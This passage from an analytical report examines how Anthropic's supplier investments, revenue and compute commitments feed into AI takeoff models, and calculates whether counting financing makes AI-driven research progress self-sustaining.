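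Amazon's cloud revenue from Anthropic includes money from both Anthropic's customers and its investors, one of which is Amazon. When that revenue rises, some of the increase could therefore be Amazon's own investment returning to it. An outsider might attribute the whole increase to customers buying more AI, and so overestimate how much of the loop's compute product sales pay for.

The amounts set a limit on how far this can go:

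| Supplier | Already invested | Promised, with conditions | Anthropic's minimum payments | Investment as a share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion | $110 billion through 2036 | 30% |
| Google | About $23 billion | $20 billion | $121.3 billion through 2033 | 35% |

Even if both suppliers invest everything they have promised and Anthropic pays it all back to them as rent, about two-thirds of the payments will have to come from other sources. The suppliers' share could rise if they lend more. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic can draw up to another $77 billion in convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, though some of that money may overlap with the promises in the table.

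The investments matter more than these percentages suggest because supplier money was available when Anthropic had few sales, while most of the rent falls due years later. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes from 2023 to 2025, according to an Amazon quarterly report cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. That alone is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2025.

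Circular money explains Anthropic's more recent results much less well. The prospectus describes the cloud providers as both customers and investors, so some of Anthropic's revenue may come from its suppliers. Anthropic's five largest customers, which the prospectus doesn't name, provide about 25% of revenue. Even if all five were suppliers spending their own money, the other 75% would have been about $12.2 billion in the first half of 2026, well above the compute bill of $8.95 billion.

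### Sharing the risk

The best defence of these deals is that they divide a risk too large for either company alone. A laboratory needs data centres before it has the revenue to pay for them, and a cloud company doesn't want to build them without a committed customer. If Amazon invests in Anthropic, it shares the gains when the models sell well and loses some of its own money when they don't. If it instead required Anthropic to pay for ten years of computing power in advance, Anthropic would bear all the risk.

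The conditions on the money support this defence. Google's promised $20 billion depends on performance targets. According to capefearadvisors, Amazon also offers Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Anthropic can therefore borrow more as its bills arrive, and Amazon shouldn't end up lending against chips it hasn't supplied.

Suppliers may also be better placed than banks to take the risk. If Anthropic stopped paying, Amazon could rent the chips to another customer, whereas a bank would have to find someone who knew how to use them. In the Big Sky deal, Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the $35 billion of debt. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and lenders who were unsure about the company could rely on Broadcom instead.

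However, the companies that share the risk could all get into trouble at the same time. A fall in demand for AI would reduce the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic, its cloud revenue and the price at which it could rent out the chips again. Broadcom would sell fewer chips just as lenders were asking it to honour its guarantees. Sharing the risk is therefore much less useful in an industry-wide downturn than when a single company gets into trouble.

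In its prospectus, quoted by The Business Times, Anthropic warns investors that some suppliers depend on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity, and that without it capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". So a laboratory with plenty of customers could still fail to get the compute it had ordered if a lender lost confidence in its supplier.

These deals may well be sensible business, but they are still investments, so any measure of how much AI pays for itself should count them separately from what customers pay.

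### What investors expect

In the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues, higher output finances further investment in compute. The model fits Anthropic poorly in 2025, when outside money covered about three-quarters of its spending beyond serving. It fits the first half of 2026 much better, because customers covered 95% of that spending. OpenAI reportedly projects that customers will pay most of its compute bill through 2030, but investors would have to trust that forecast before the revenue arrives.

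Expectations matter most when a laboratory orders compute. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Much of the compute it used in early 2026 was therefore ordered in late 2024 and early 2025, when its revenue was less than a tenth as large. Customers paid the rent when it fell due, but suppliers had accepted the orders long before those customers signed up. The commitments of $900.9 billion follow the same pattern on a much larger scale.

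Anthropic's shift from investor to customer funding is evidence for the view that money is separate from AI research. Investors funded most of its research in 2025 and customers funded most of it in 2026, but the change did not affect what counted as research. Its savings at the end of June would have paid for about 11 years of research compute at that half-year's rate, if it had no other costs or commitments. A laboratory with savings that large can keep improving its models for a long time without selling anything.

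Better AI attracts investment as well as sales, because a better model raises investors' expectations. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, and over that period it raised far more from investors than it earned from customers. On this view, investment belongs in the self-improvement loop along with sales, and may be the fastest part of it.

But investors' expectations can change even when the technology hasn't. In October 2026, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances at an investor event. By November, its planned price range implied a valuation of at most about $1.02 trillion, roughly half the earlier figure, without a comparable decline in its models. An estimate of how strongly better AI attracts money could therefore be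 badly out of date within weeks.

This instability is good evidence that finance is an input people control, since the money depends on what investors and lenders believe. But investors and lenders have less control once they have paid. Anthropic already holds enough cash to cover more than a year of its contracted payments, and roughly three-quarters of its commitments have no disclosed exit right or unmet condition. Investors who wanted to slow its growth in 2027 could refuse to give it more money, but it has already ordered much of the compute it will use that year.

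## How takeoff models represent investment and its limits

Takeoff models are mathematical models of how fast AI improves once it contributes to its own development. Because they can't include every contract and lending decision, each uses a simple rule for how much compute developers buy. Two analysts who agree about how algorithms improve can still reach very different forecasts if one assumes spending stops growing next year and the other assumes it doubles.

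### No new chips

The simplest rule holds the stock of compute fixed, so better AI doesn't lead to new spending and the laboratory is limited to the compute it already has. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use this rule in their work on software-driven takeoff, as do Eth and Davidson. Cunningham and colleagues start with it, then let output fund more chips.

Even keeping a fixed stock of chips requires some spending, because chips fail and go out of date. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, uses an estimate that compute hardware loses about 30% of its capacity a year. At that rate, if Larkfield stopped buying chips, it would have about a third of its compute left after three years (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). The real loss would be smaller, because part of the 30% is obsolescence and an outdated chip still runs.

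Assuming a fixed stock of chips would matter little in a takeoff that lasted six months. Over five years, however, it means that investors keep paying to replace Larkfield's chips but never pay for more, however well or badly its models sell, and few would do that for long.

### A growth rate chosen in advance

Cunningham and colleagues credit Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model as an early formal model of AI takeoff. In this model, spending grows at an assumed rate at first, then faster once AI has proved economically valuable, until it reaches a cap set as a share of world output.

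Suppose spending starts at 0.1% of world output, the cap is 1%, and output stays constant. Spending grows 25% a year before AI proves its value and doubles every year afterwards. These numbers are invented, but they show how the timing of the trigger affects the result:

| When AI proves its value | Years until spending reaches the cap |
|---|---|
| At the start | 3.3 |
| After 2 years | 4.7 |
| After 4 years | 6.0 |
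| Never | 10.3 |

Spending grows at the early rate until the trigger and can grow at the later rate only after it. The early rate therefore has little effect if the trigger comes soon, and the later rate has none if the trigger never comes. Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as the world economy.

The rule also affects how long the takeoff lasts. Davidson's model defines a gap between AI that starts to have a large effect on the economy and AI that can do every task, measured as an increase in effective compute. *GATE* borrows this gap and calls it the "FLOP gap". If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI crosses it in four years. If effective compute grows only threefold a year, crossing it takes more than eight. A different assumption about spending can therefore turn a fast takeoff into a slow one, even if work is equally hard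 to automate.

This model represents people's reaction to AI only as a single switch from slower to faster growth, and its investors never doubt AI's value once they have seen it.

### A constant share of output

Davidson and colleagues (2026) include an economic loop in their condition for explosive growth. They assume that society always invests the same share of its output in machines. Spending on new machines therefore doubles when output doubles, and only output limits it.

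The share of output that a society saves affects how many machines it adds each year, but not whether growth accelerates. A society that saves 40% of its output adds twice as many machines each year as one that saves 20%. In both societies, though, a 1% rise in output leads to 1% more spending on machines, and acceleration depends on this percentage response.

If people saved a smaller share of their income as they got richer, a 1% rise in output might raise spending on machines by only 0.5%. Davidson and colleagues argue that letting people adjust their saving would not reverse their result. This is plausible because, in their model, the share of work that AI must take over for explosive growth would rise only from about 13% to about 17% even if saving adjusted so that the budget for machines stopped growing.

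The argument needs the budget to stay roughly level, since better chip designs help only if somebody buys the chips. Gradual changes in household saving probably wouldn't cut the budget to almost nothing, but if a few large lenders suddenly lost confidence, the cut might come closer to that.

### A planner with the whole world's budget

In *GATE*, the amount of investment is an output of the model. An imaginary planner divides everything the world produces among consumption, compute, chip research, software research, and other machines and buildings. The planner chooses the division that maximizes a typical household's welfare over its whole future, counting later years less than earlier ones.

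This planner buys more compute when the work it will automate is worth more than the consumption the household gives up today. Investment can't exceed total output, but the cost of expanding quickly usually limits it much sooner. If the world tries to add too many chips at once, it runs short of factories and specialised equipment, and each additional chip costs more. *GATE* multiplies the basic price of new compute by

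((1 + ax)ᵏ − 1) / (kax)

where x is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, a is a number of years that controls how soon costs start to rise, and k controls how steeply they rise. The model uses values of k above 2. With a = 1 and k = 3, adding a quarter to the stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the basic price per chip. Doubling the stock costs 2.3 times as much per chip, and quadrupling it costs seven times as much.

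These costs act as a brake, so the results depend on how accurate they are. A review that Epoch AI published alongside the model calls some of its assumptions about adjustment costs "controversial", but praises the equations for giving economists something to debate.

Even with this limit, the best amount for the world to invest in AI in 2025 would have been $25 trillion in some simulations, according to Epoch AI. The roughly $725 billion that four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026 is about 3% of that. The simulated optimum is so high largely because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture a large part of it.

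The gap may mean that the world is underinvesting in AI, a possibility Epoch AI takes seriously. But the planner also has advantages that no investor has. It can divert a fifth of the world's output from consumption without having to persuade anyone, and it counts every benefit to the household as a return. A pension fund that lends to a data-centre company earns only interest, even if the data centre helps to cure a disease.

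*GATE* allows for part of this problem with an optional setting that makes the planner see only some of the benefits of research. The planner then invests less in chips and software, and AI improves more slowly. *GATE* leaves out prices, interest rates and competition between laboratories, and acknowledges that its planner may misrepresent how fast AI develops when rival firms make the decisions. Its $25 trillion figure is best understood as an estimate of how much might be worth spending under the model's assumptions, not a forecast of what boards and lenders will approve.

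### Revenue as a sign of progress

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how soon advanced AI will arrive, added revenue to its model in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, estimates when AI will become an "Automated Coder". They define this as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

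They estimate the capability this would take in three ways, which they call anchors. The first uses the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. The second, which they weight most heavily, uses how much AI speeds up software engineers' work. The third uses the leading AI developer's annualised revenue, because they expect AI good enough to replace engineers to bring in a recognisable amount of money.

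The revenue anchor is based on the relationship between revenue and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI. The method extends this relationship and uses a guess of how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. That revenue corresponds to an ECI score, which is then used to estimate a date.

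The index was rising by about 15 points a year in August, so if the past relationship held, revenue would grow tenfold every year. Anthropic's revenue did grow that fast for several years, but the forecasters expect it to slow soon. Their middle estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate, with the index rising at the same pace, revenue would grow tenfold for every 18 to 21 points instead of every 15.

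This slowdown doesn't reduce compute in the model. The model uses revenue as a sign of capability and takes the amount of compute from a separate series of inputs that the forecasters prepare in advance. Halstead notes that they had not updated those inputs since December, although he had become more optimistic about AI capital expenditure in the meantime. If a leading laboratory raised enough money to double its budget, the model would show no effect until someone edited the inputs.

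The distinction between a revenue anchor and an economic feedback loop matters in a price war. If laboratories halved their prices without selling more, AI with a given ECI score would earn half as much revenue. A forecaster using the revenue anchor would have to decide whether to lower the revenue expected from an Automated Coder too. If they didn't, the forecast would move later, because AI would need a higher score to earn the same amount. In an economic feedback loop, the price war would delay AI because laboratories could afford fewer chips.

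The forecasters allow for feedback through hardware and the wider economy, but mostly by adjusting the models' results. Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model produces because AI could automate chip research, chip production and the general economy. Halstead caps the length of the slowest simulated takeoffs for a similar reason.

The three anchors gave similar dates, which made the forecasters a little more confident, although they note that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fit their existing views. The August dates are probably outdated, since the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", on November 10.

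### Investors who can change their minds

An investor who loses confidence makes almost no difference in any of these models:

| Model | What sets spending on compute | What raises it | Ceiling | Effect of lost confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Nothing, as the stock is fixed | Nothing | Existing chips | None |
| Davidson (2023) | An assumed growth rate | AI proves its value | A share of world output | None |
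| Davidson and colleagues | A constant share of output | Output grows | Total output | None unless output falls |
| *GATE* | A planner maximising welfare | Automation is worth more | Total output, with rising costs before that | Only with an optional setting |
| AI Futures Project | Inputs prepared in advance | Forecasters revise the inputs | None beyond the inputs | None |

A model in which investors could change their minds would need at least three additions. Investors would need expectations that could turn out wrong. Laboratories would need debts or contracts on which they could default. Lenders would need the option to refuse to lend, even when a laboratory's technology was improving.

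*GATE* comes closest because it has an optional version in which the planner doesn't know how much work AI will eventually be able to do. The planner might consider three possibilities equally likely: automation stops at 40% of tasks, stops at 70%, or continues until AI can do everything. All three look the same at first. If AI passes 40%, the planner rules out the first possibility, gives each of the others a probability of 50%, and makes a new investment plan.

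Uncertainty makes the planner invest less at first, or delay investing, because the money might go into AI that never automates much more. According to Epoch AI, the planner can still reinvest more than a fifth of yearly output in AI under uncertainty. So, at least in this model, uncertainty about the technology alone doesn't bring investment down close to its actual level.

*GATE* also assumes that the true path always leads to full automation, so whenever its planner learns something, it rules out one of the pessimistic possibilities. The planner can therefore become more confident over time, but never less. It would never act like the investors who cut their valuation of Anthropic by a quarter in a week.

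Allowing for default and for lenders' refusal to lend would change the results more. Suppose Larkfield has revenue of $4 billion and expects it to triple within a year. It signs a contract for $7 billion of compute, starting when the year ends. Revenue rises by only half, to $6 billion, so Larkfield can't pay for the compute, let alone its staff. A lender could cover the gap. But if the lender doubts that revenue will recover, Larkfield defaults and another company gets the chips.

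Under a rule in which spending follows revenue, Larkfield's revenue and compute would both be up 50%. The rule lets spending rise or fall smoothly with revenue, but a contract signed in advance does not.

With all three additions, the same technology could lead to two outcomes, depending on what lenders expected. If they expected Larkfield to succeed, they would pay for the compute that might make its next model good enough to sell. If they expected it to fail, they would refuse, and without the compute Larkfield probably would fail. The financing response could then be large one month and zero the next, so a single number, such as the 1 that Cunningham and colleagues assume, would describe it poorly when lenders changed their minds.

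Government refusal is easier to impose on a model from outside. Users of *GATE* can cap the largest training run or tax new hardware. The August version of the AI Futures Project's model simulates the leading company's training runs, partly so that its creators can estimate the effects of policies that reduce compute. In both cases, the user chooses the refusal, and nothing inside the model causes it. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which rules out a deliberate slowdown.

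### Two years for chips, three months for a model

Elasticities show whether each trip around a loop adds more than the last, but not how long a trip takes. If each trip made AI 1.5 times as capable, AI would become about five times as capable in a year with three-month trips, but only 1.3 times as capable with 18-month trips.

Forethought estimates that training a new model takes three months. Turning money into working chips takes much longer. Amodei estimated that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, and Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When the world's chip factories are already full, new ones have to be built first. *GATE* cites an estimate of 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of a factory's construction to production.

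If a laboratory's revenue rose in January 2027 and it ordered a data centre with the extra money, the new chips might start running in mid-2028. In the meantime, the laboratory could train six more models, one after another, but only on the chips it already had.

Most of the models leave out this delay. The planner in *GATE* can get compute quickly by paying a higher price, but no price may be high enough to finish a two-year chip factory in two months. In August, the AI Futures Project added a delay on the software side. Its takeoff model now accounts for the time a laboratory needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better methods, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

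A laboratory can shorten the wait by renting existing chips, as Anthropic did at a high price in 2026. This speeds up its own loop but doesn't add to the world's supply of chips, so another customer has to go without. The industry can shorten the wait only by ordering chips before the revenue arrives, as Anthropic and its suppliers did in 2024 and 2025. A model in which spending follows current revenue would have dated those orders at least a year later than they happened.

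### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take spending on compute as given and work out how a compute slowdown would affect AI's ability. They measure ability by METR's time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, AI's time horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate.

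In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which in turn improves only when researchers have more compute for experiments. If both kinds of compute grow together, then

growth of time horizon = r × (1 + q) × growth of compute

Here r is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, and q is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more compute for experiments. The researchers estimate r at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for q at OpenAI.

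If compute doubles twice a year, these figures give about 1.8 doublings of the time horizon a year, or one about every seven months, which matches the historical trend. If compute doubles only once a year, the horizon also grows half as fast, doubling about every 14 months, because algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. The projected compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030, and that computing power per dollar would keep improving as before.

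| Milestone | Effect of the projected slowdown |
|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, half of them completed | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| Month-long tasks, 80% of them completed | 7 years later than the past trend suggests |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth slows. If growth halved in 2028, a milestone due one year later would arrive one year late, and a milestone due five years later would arrive five years late. An AI system needs to be more capable to complete 80% of tasks than to complete half of them, so the 80% milestone comes later on the trend and is delayed longer.

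The researchers tested one part of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which contains models of several sizes trained with the same methods. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar percentage rate, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delays would be even longer, and a week-long horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

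The largest uncertainty is whether algorithmic progress depends so heavily on compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of researchers, human or AI, never limits this progress, which rules out acceleration from software alone. They also tried a version in which human staff contribute to research and keep growing in number as compute growth slows. In that version, halving compute growth reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But they didn't test the effect of letting laboratories add millions of AI researchers. If those researchers could find better methods with few experiments, a slowdown in spending would cause a much shorter delay.

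*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, predicts a milder effect, in which limits on compute slow progress somewhat and developers partly make up for this by investing more in algorithms. METR also thinks AI will probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours.

The exact dates are also outdated. In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, much shorter than seven months. Starting from this faster trend would bring the milestones forward. OpenAI's spending plans have also changed. The more durable finding is that, if algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, a few years of slower spending can delay advanced AI by about as many years or more.

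### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Spending on compute can grow faster than the world economy for years, but not indefinitely, because even the most optimistic investors can't spend more than the world produces. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has so far depended on growing compute, and that a shortage of power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, may limit compute in future.

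It is possible to calculate how long a given growth rate could last:

years = ln(target share ÷ current share) ÷ ln((1 + spending growth) ÷ (1 + output growth))

The four hyperscalers plan to spend $725 billion in 2026, which is about 0.6% of world output if output is roughly $120 trillion. This is only a convenient starting point, because not all of that money goes on AI and other companies buy chips too. The table assumes world output grows 5% a year in dollars.

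| Annual growth in spending | Years to reach 5% of world output | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.1 | 16.1 | 20.1 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

If spending doubles every year, it reaches 10% of world output in just over four years. Raising the ceiling to 20% allows only one more year of growth. When growth is this fast, it therefore matters little whether a modeller assumes people would tolerate 10% or 20%. If spending grows 25% a year, the higher ceiling allows four more years of growth.

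Compute could keep growing after spending reached the ceiling, because each dollar should still buy more computing power as chips improve. Better algorithms can also let the same chips do more. If AI made the economy grow much faster, the ceiling would rise too. With output growing 30% a year, as in the Epoch AI modelling of cheap robots that Todd cites, spending could also grow 30% a year without taking up a larger share of output. The economic feedback loop could then continue, but spending could no longer rise faster than output.

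*GATE* also has a physical ceiling, based on how much heat the Earth can get rid of. It caps computers' energy use at 1% of the solar energy the planet receives, enough to support as much computation as nearly seven quadrillion Nvidia H100 chips. At *GATE*'s price of $30,000 per H100, that many chips would cost more than a million times what the world produces in a year. Technology would have to improve enormously before heat became a tighter limit than money.

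Revenue has a ceiling for the same reason. If Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion in October 2026 grew tenfold a year, it would reach $81 trillion in three years, about two-thirds of what the world now produces annually. At fivefold growth, the lower end of the AI Futures Project's estimate, it would reach about $10 trillion in three years and $51 trillion in four, about what all the world's workers now earn in a year. Even this slower growth couldn't last four years unless AI replaced most human labour or made the economy much larger.

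## Whether counting money changes the verdict

A loop that reaches a ceiling after only a few years can still speed up AI progress a great deal before then. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that when compute stays fixed and only research feeds back into better AI, the loop has a little over half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. They left money out partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

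Adding money to their numbers can raise the result above the threshold. They leave estimating the full condition to future work, so the extension below and all the totals are this report's own arithmetic.

### The estimate without money

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In effect, they ask whether a model that scores one point higher helps research enough to add at least one more point.

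They estimate that 1% higher algorithmic efficiency raises the score on ECI, their capability scale, by 0.065 points (an elasticity of 6.5), so gaining a full point takes about 15% higher efficiency. They also estimate that the return to research is about 1, meaning that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% for progress to accelerate by itself.

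The estimate of how much productivity has risen comes from comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores about 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. Studies from that time found no clear gain in engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

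One extra point brings 9% more research effort, which makes algorithms 9% more efficient and adds 0.56 of a point. That 0.56 adds another 0.32, and because each round is smaller than the last, the total levels off at about 2.3 points. AI's help with research therefore more than doubles the original gain.

Cunningham and colleagues also apply the 15% threshold to Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, which they put one point apart. The gap is 1.8 points in Epoch AI's data from September 2026, so Opus 4.8 would have to raise research effort over Opus 4.7 by about 30%, rather than 15%, to meet the threshold.

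### How reliable the inputs are

The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs, meaning staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, but they cite estimates for algorithmic efficiency at leading laboratories that range from 2.5-fold to tenfold growth a year. Without counting money, the loop would score 0.47 at the low end of that range and 1.18 at the high end. The growth of research inputs is also uncertain, because laboratories don't disclose how much they spend on running AI researchers.

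The figure of 6.5 comes from models trained with different amounts of compute. Applying it to algorithms assumes that halving the compute a model needs is worth as much as doubling the compute available. However, past improvements seem to have helped large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping unless compute grows too. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would then stop making progress, and money would matter much more than the estimate implies. But researchers may have developed methods for large runs only because they expected compute to keep growing. If chips were scarce, they might look for methods that suit small runs.

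The 9% is the weakest of the three inputs. Two of the economists, writing for METR, call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model and describe the whole calibration as "very loose".

The fourfold gain comes from Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used for the 16 points. The figure is an average of widely varying answers from technical staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that it is unclear what Anthropic means by the figure and that almost nothing about the survey is public.

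Other evidence suggests a smaller gain. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated that it multiplied the value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The ECI frontier rose by about 14 points over that year, so the multiplier grew by about 3% per point. METR suspects even these estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

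Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts instead from the eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merges. If coding was half of a researcher's work and AI didn't help with the other half, eight times as much code would make the researcher about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of 8). Some of the extra code may be wordy or barely useful, so his central estimate is about 2.5 times. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

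Productive researchers still need compute to test ideas. Kwa's rule of thumb gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, so a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity speeds up research by a factor of only 2.1 (4 to the power of 0.55). That would reduce the 9% to about 5%. Anthropic seems to give labour even less weight. It estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would require roughly ten times the gain its staff reported, whereas Kwa thinks a 3.5-fold gain could be enough.

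An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that AI currently doubles coding speed and that the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months. If the index rises 15 points a year, each point now adds about 5.5% to coding speed. That figure would climb towards 11% as the gain grew, still short of the 15% threshold. But Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that the gain doubles about every three and a half months, which would eventually bring the figure to the threshold.

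### Adding the compute that revenue buys

The full condition adds the effects of extra training compute and extra research compute to the core loop. In the version published by Cunningham and colleagues, compute grows one-for-one with revenue, so the financing response, f, is 1. A version in which people choose how much to spend multiplies both added effects by f.

Three more simplifications make the condition usable with the available figures. Laboratories publish almost nothing about their spending on data, so the calculation leaves data out. It applies the same 6.5 to training compute and algorithmic efficiency, as Cunningham and colleagues do. It also treats compute as two-thirds of research spending, based on an estimate they cite that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

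Under their assumptions, an input's share of spending also shows how much research it adds. If another dollar spent on chips produced more research than another dollar spent on salaries, managers would keep moving money to chips until an extra dollar produced the same amount of research either way. With compute at two-thirds of spending, 1% more research compute therefore raises research effort by about 0.67%.

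Let u be the proportional rise in research effort for each ECI point, and y the proportional rise in revenue. One extra point then brings back

6.5u + 6.5fy + (2/3 × 6.5)fy = 6.5u + 10.8fy

The three parts are AI's own contribution to research, larger training runs, and more compute for research. Progress accelerates if their total is above 1.

For example, suppose research effort grows fourfold over 16 index points and revenue grows threefold over 15. Then u is ln(4)/16, or about 0.087, and y is ln(3)/15, or about 0.073. With f at 1, one extra point raises revenue and compute by about 7.3%. The larger training run adds 0.48 of a point and the extra research compute adds 0.32. Together with the 0.56 from AI's own research, the original point leads to 1.36 further points.

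### Four cases

Revenue at the leading AI developer has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in ECI, and the AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on this relationship. Cunningham and colleagues put typical revenue growth at about threefold a year, with Anthropic as an exception. ECI rises by about 15 points a year, so their estimate is equivalent to roughly threefold growth per 15 points.

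The table uses both growth rates and a twofold rise in research effort, which is roughly what the fourfold gain becomes after Kwa's adjustment for compute. In the last row, better AI causes only half of the revenue growth, measured in logarithms. The totals are this report's own arithmetic.

| Research effort over 16 points | Revenue over 15 points | AI's own research | Training compute | Research compute | Total if f = 1 | f needed for a total of 1 |
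|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | Tenfold | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.2 | 0.26 |
| Fourfold | Threefold | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.36 | 0.55 |
| Twofold | Threefold | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Twofold | Threefold, half of it due to better AI | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 1.81 |

Progress accelerates by itself in three of the four cases when money is counted, and in none of them when it isn't. As in the growth model of Davidson and colleagues, loops that are each too weak to reach 1 alone can reach it together.

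The tenfold case is suspiciously strong because training compute alone brings back 0.998 of a point. A laboratory could then almost reach self-sustaining acceleration without any AI researchers.

The third case is too close to call. If compute counts for two-thirds of research, labour should arguably count for one-third, less than the 0.55 in Kwa's rule. A fourfold gain in researchers' productivity would then multiply research effort by only 1.6, and the total with threefold revenue growth would be 0.98.

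Money also matters when the total stays below 1. In the last case, one extra point would eventually become about 1.4 points through AI's own research alone, and about 3.1 points with the extra compute included.

### What investors and boards can change

In the case with fourfold research effort and threefold revenue, progress accelerates by itself only if f is at least about 0.55. Suppose a board that has been putting all its revenue growth into compute becomes worried about debt, and now raises compute spending by only 3% for each 10% rise in revenue (f = 0.3). The total then falls from 1.36 to 0.80. If lenders and managers stop all expansion, it falls to 0.56.

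Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of f. Its revenue rose nearly fifteenfold over the year to the second quarter of 2026, while its compute costs rose fourfold, which implies an f of about 0.5 (ln 4 / ln 14.7). But its commitments, mostly for future compute, grew slightly faster than its annualised revenue between the end of 2025 and autumn 2026, which implies an f of about 1.

The difference probably comes mainly from how far ahead Anthropic orders compute. Neither number measures how much of the spending was a response to revenue, since both could have risen because investors expected better models. An f of 0.5 would be slightly too low for acceleration if revenue grew threefold, but more than enough if it grew tenfold, which is closer to Anthropic's record.

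Investors can also push f above 1. If a 10% rise in revenue convinced them the market would be much larger than they had thought, they might pay for 15% more compute. In the case with twofold research effort and threefold revenue, an f of 1.5 would raise the total from 1.08 to 1.47.

### One definition, two answers

As with Larkfield's speed-up, the verdict depends on whether compute counts as an input from outside the loop. Cunningham and colleagues list compute as an outside input in their definition of self-sustaining acceleration, so only the first part of the formula applies. A laboratory with fourfold research effort and threefold revenue then scores 0.56, so its progress isn't self-sustaining.

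In the economic model, however, money generated by the loop pays for compute. The same laboratory then scores 1.36, and its progress is self-sustaining. Analysts who agreed on every number could therefore give a regulator opposite answers.

Both answers are useful if the analyst says what stays fixed. The 0.56 suggests that progress would slow if compute and staff stopped growing, while the 1.36 suggests that it would accelerate for as long as people kept turning revenue into compute at the same rate. A regulator who heard only "not self-sustaining" might see no need to watch the laboratory's chip orders.

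Cunningham and colleagues say that output in their model can also mean a laboratory's whole budget, including what it raises from investors. On that reading, the loop includes any investment that better AI attracts. Counting only customers' money would put most of Anthropic's 2025 spending outside the loop and most of its early 2026 spending inside it.

### What the index has done since 2024

These totals can be checked against past ECI scores. On the scale Cunningham and colleagues use, a steady yearly gain in ECI points means capability is growing at a constant rate. If the total were above 1, the yearly gain should keep increasing.

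Counting money has not changed the verdict so far. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at about 14 points a year. The annual rate was 14.8 points from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The scores aren't precise enough to rule out a change. Epoch AI's 90% range for Fable 5 is consistent with gains of about 11 to 19 points a year in the second period. A small acceleration could easily go undetected, but a large one would be harder to miss.

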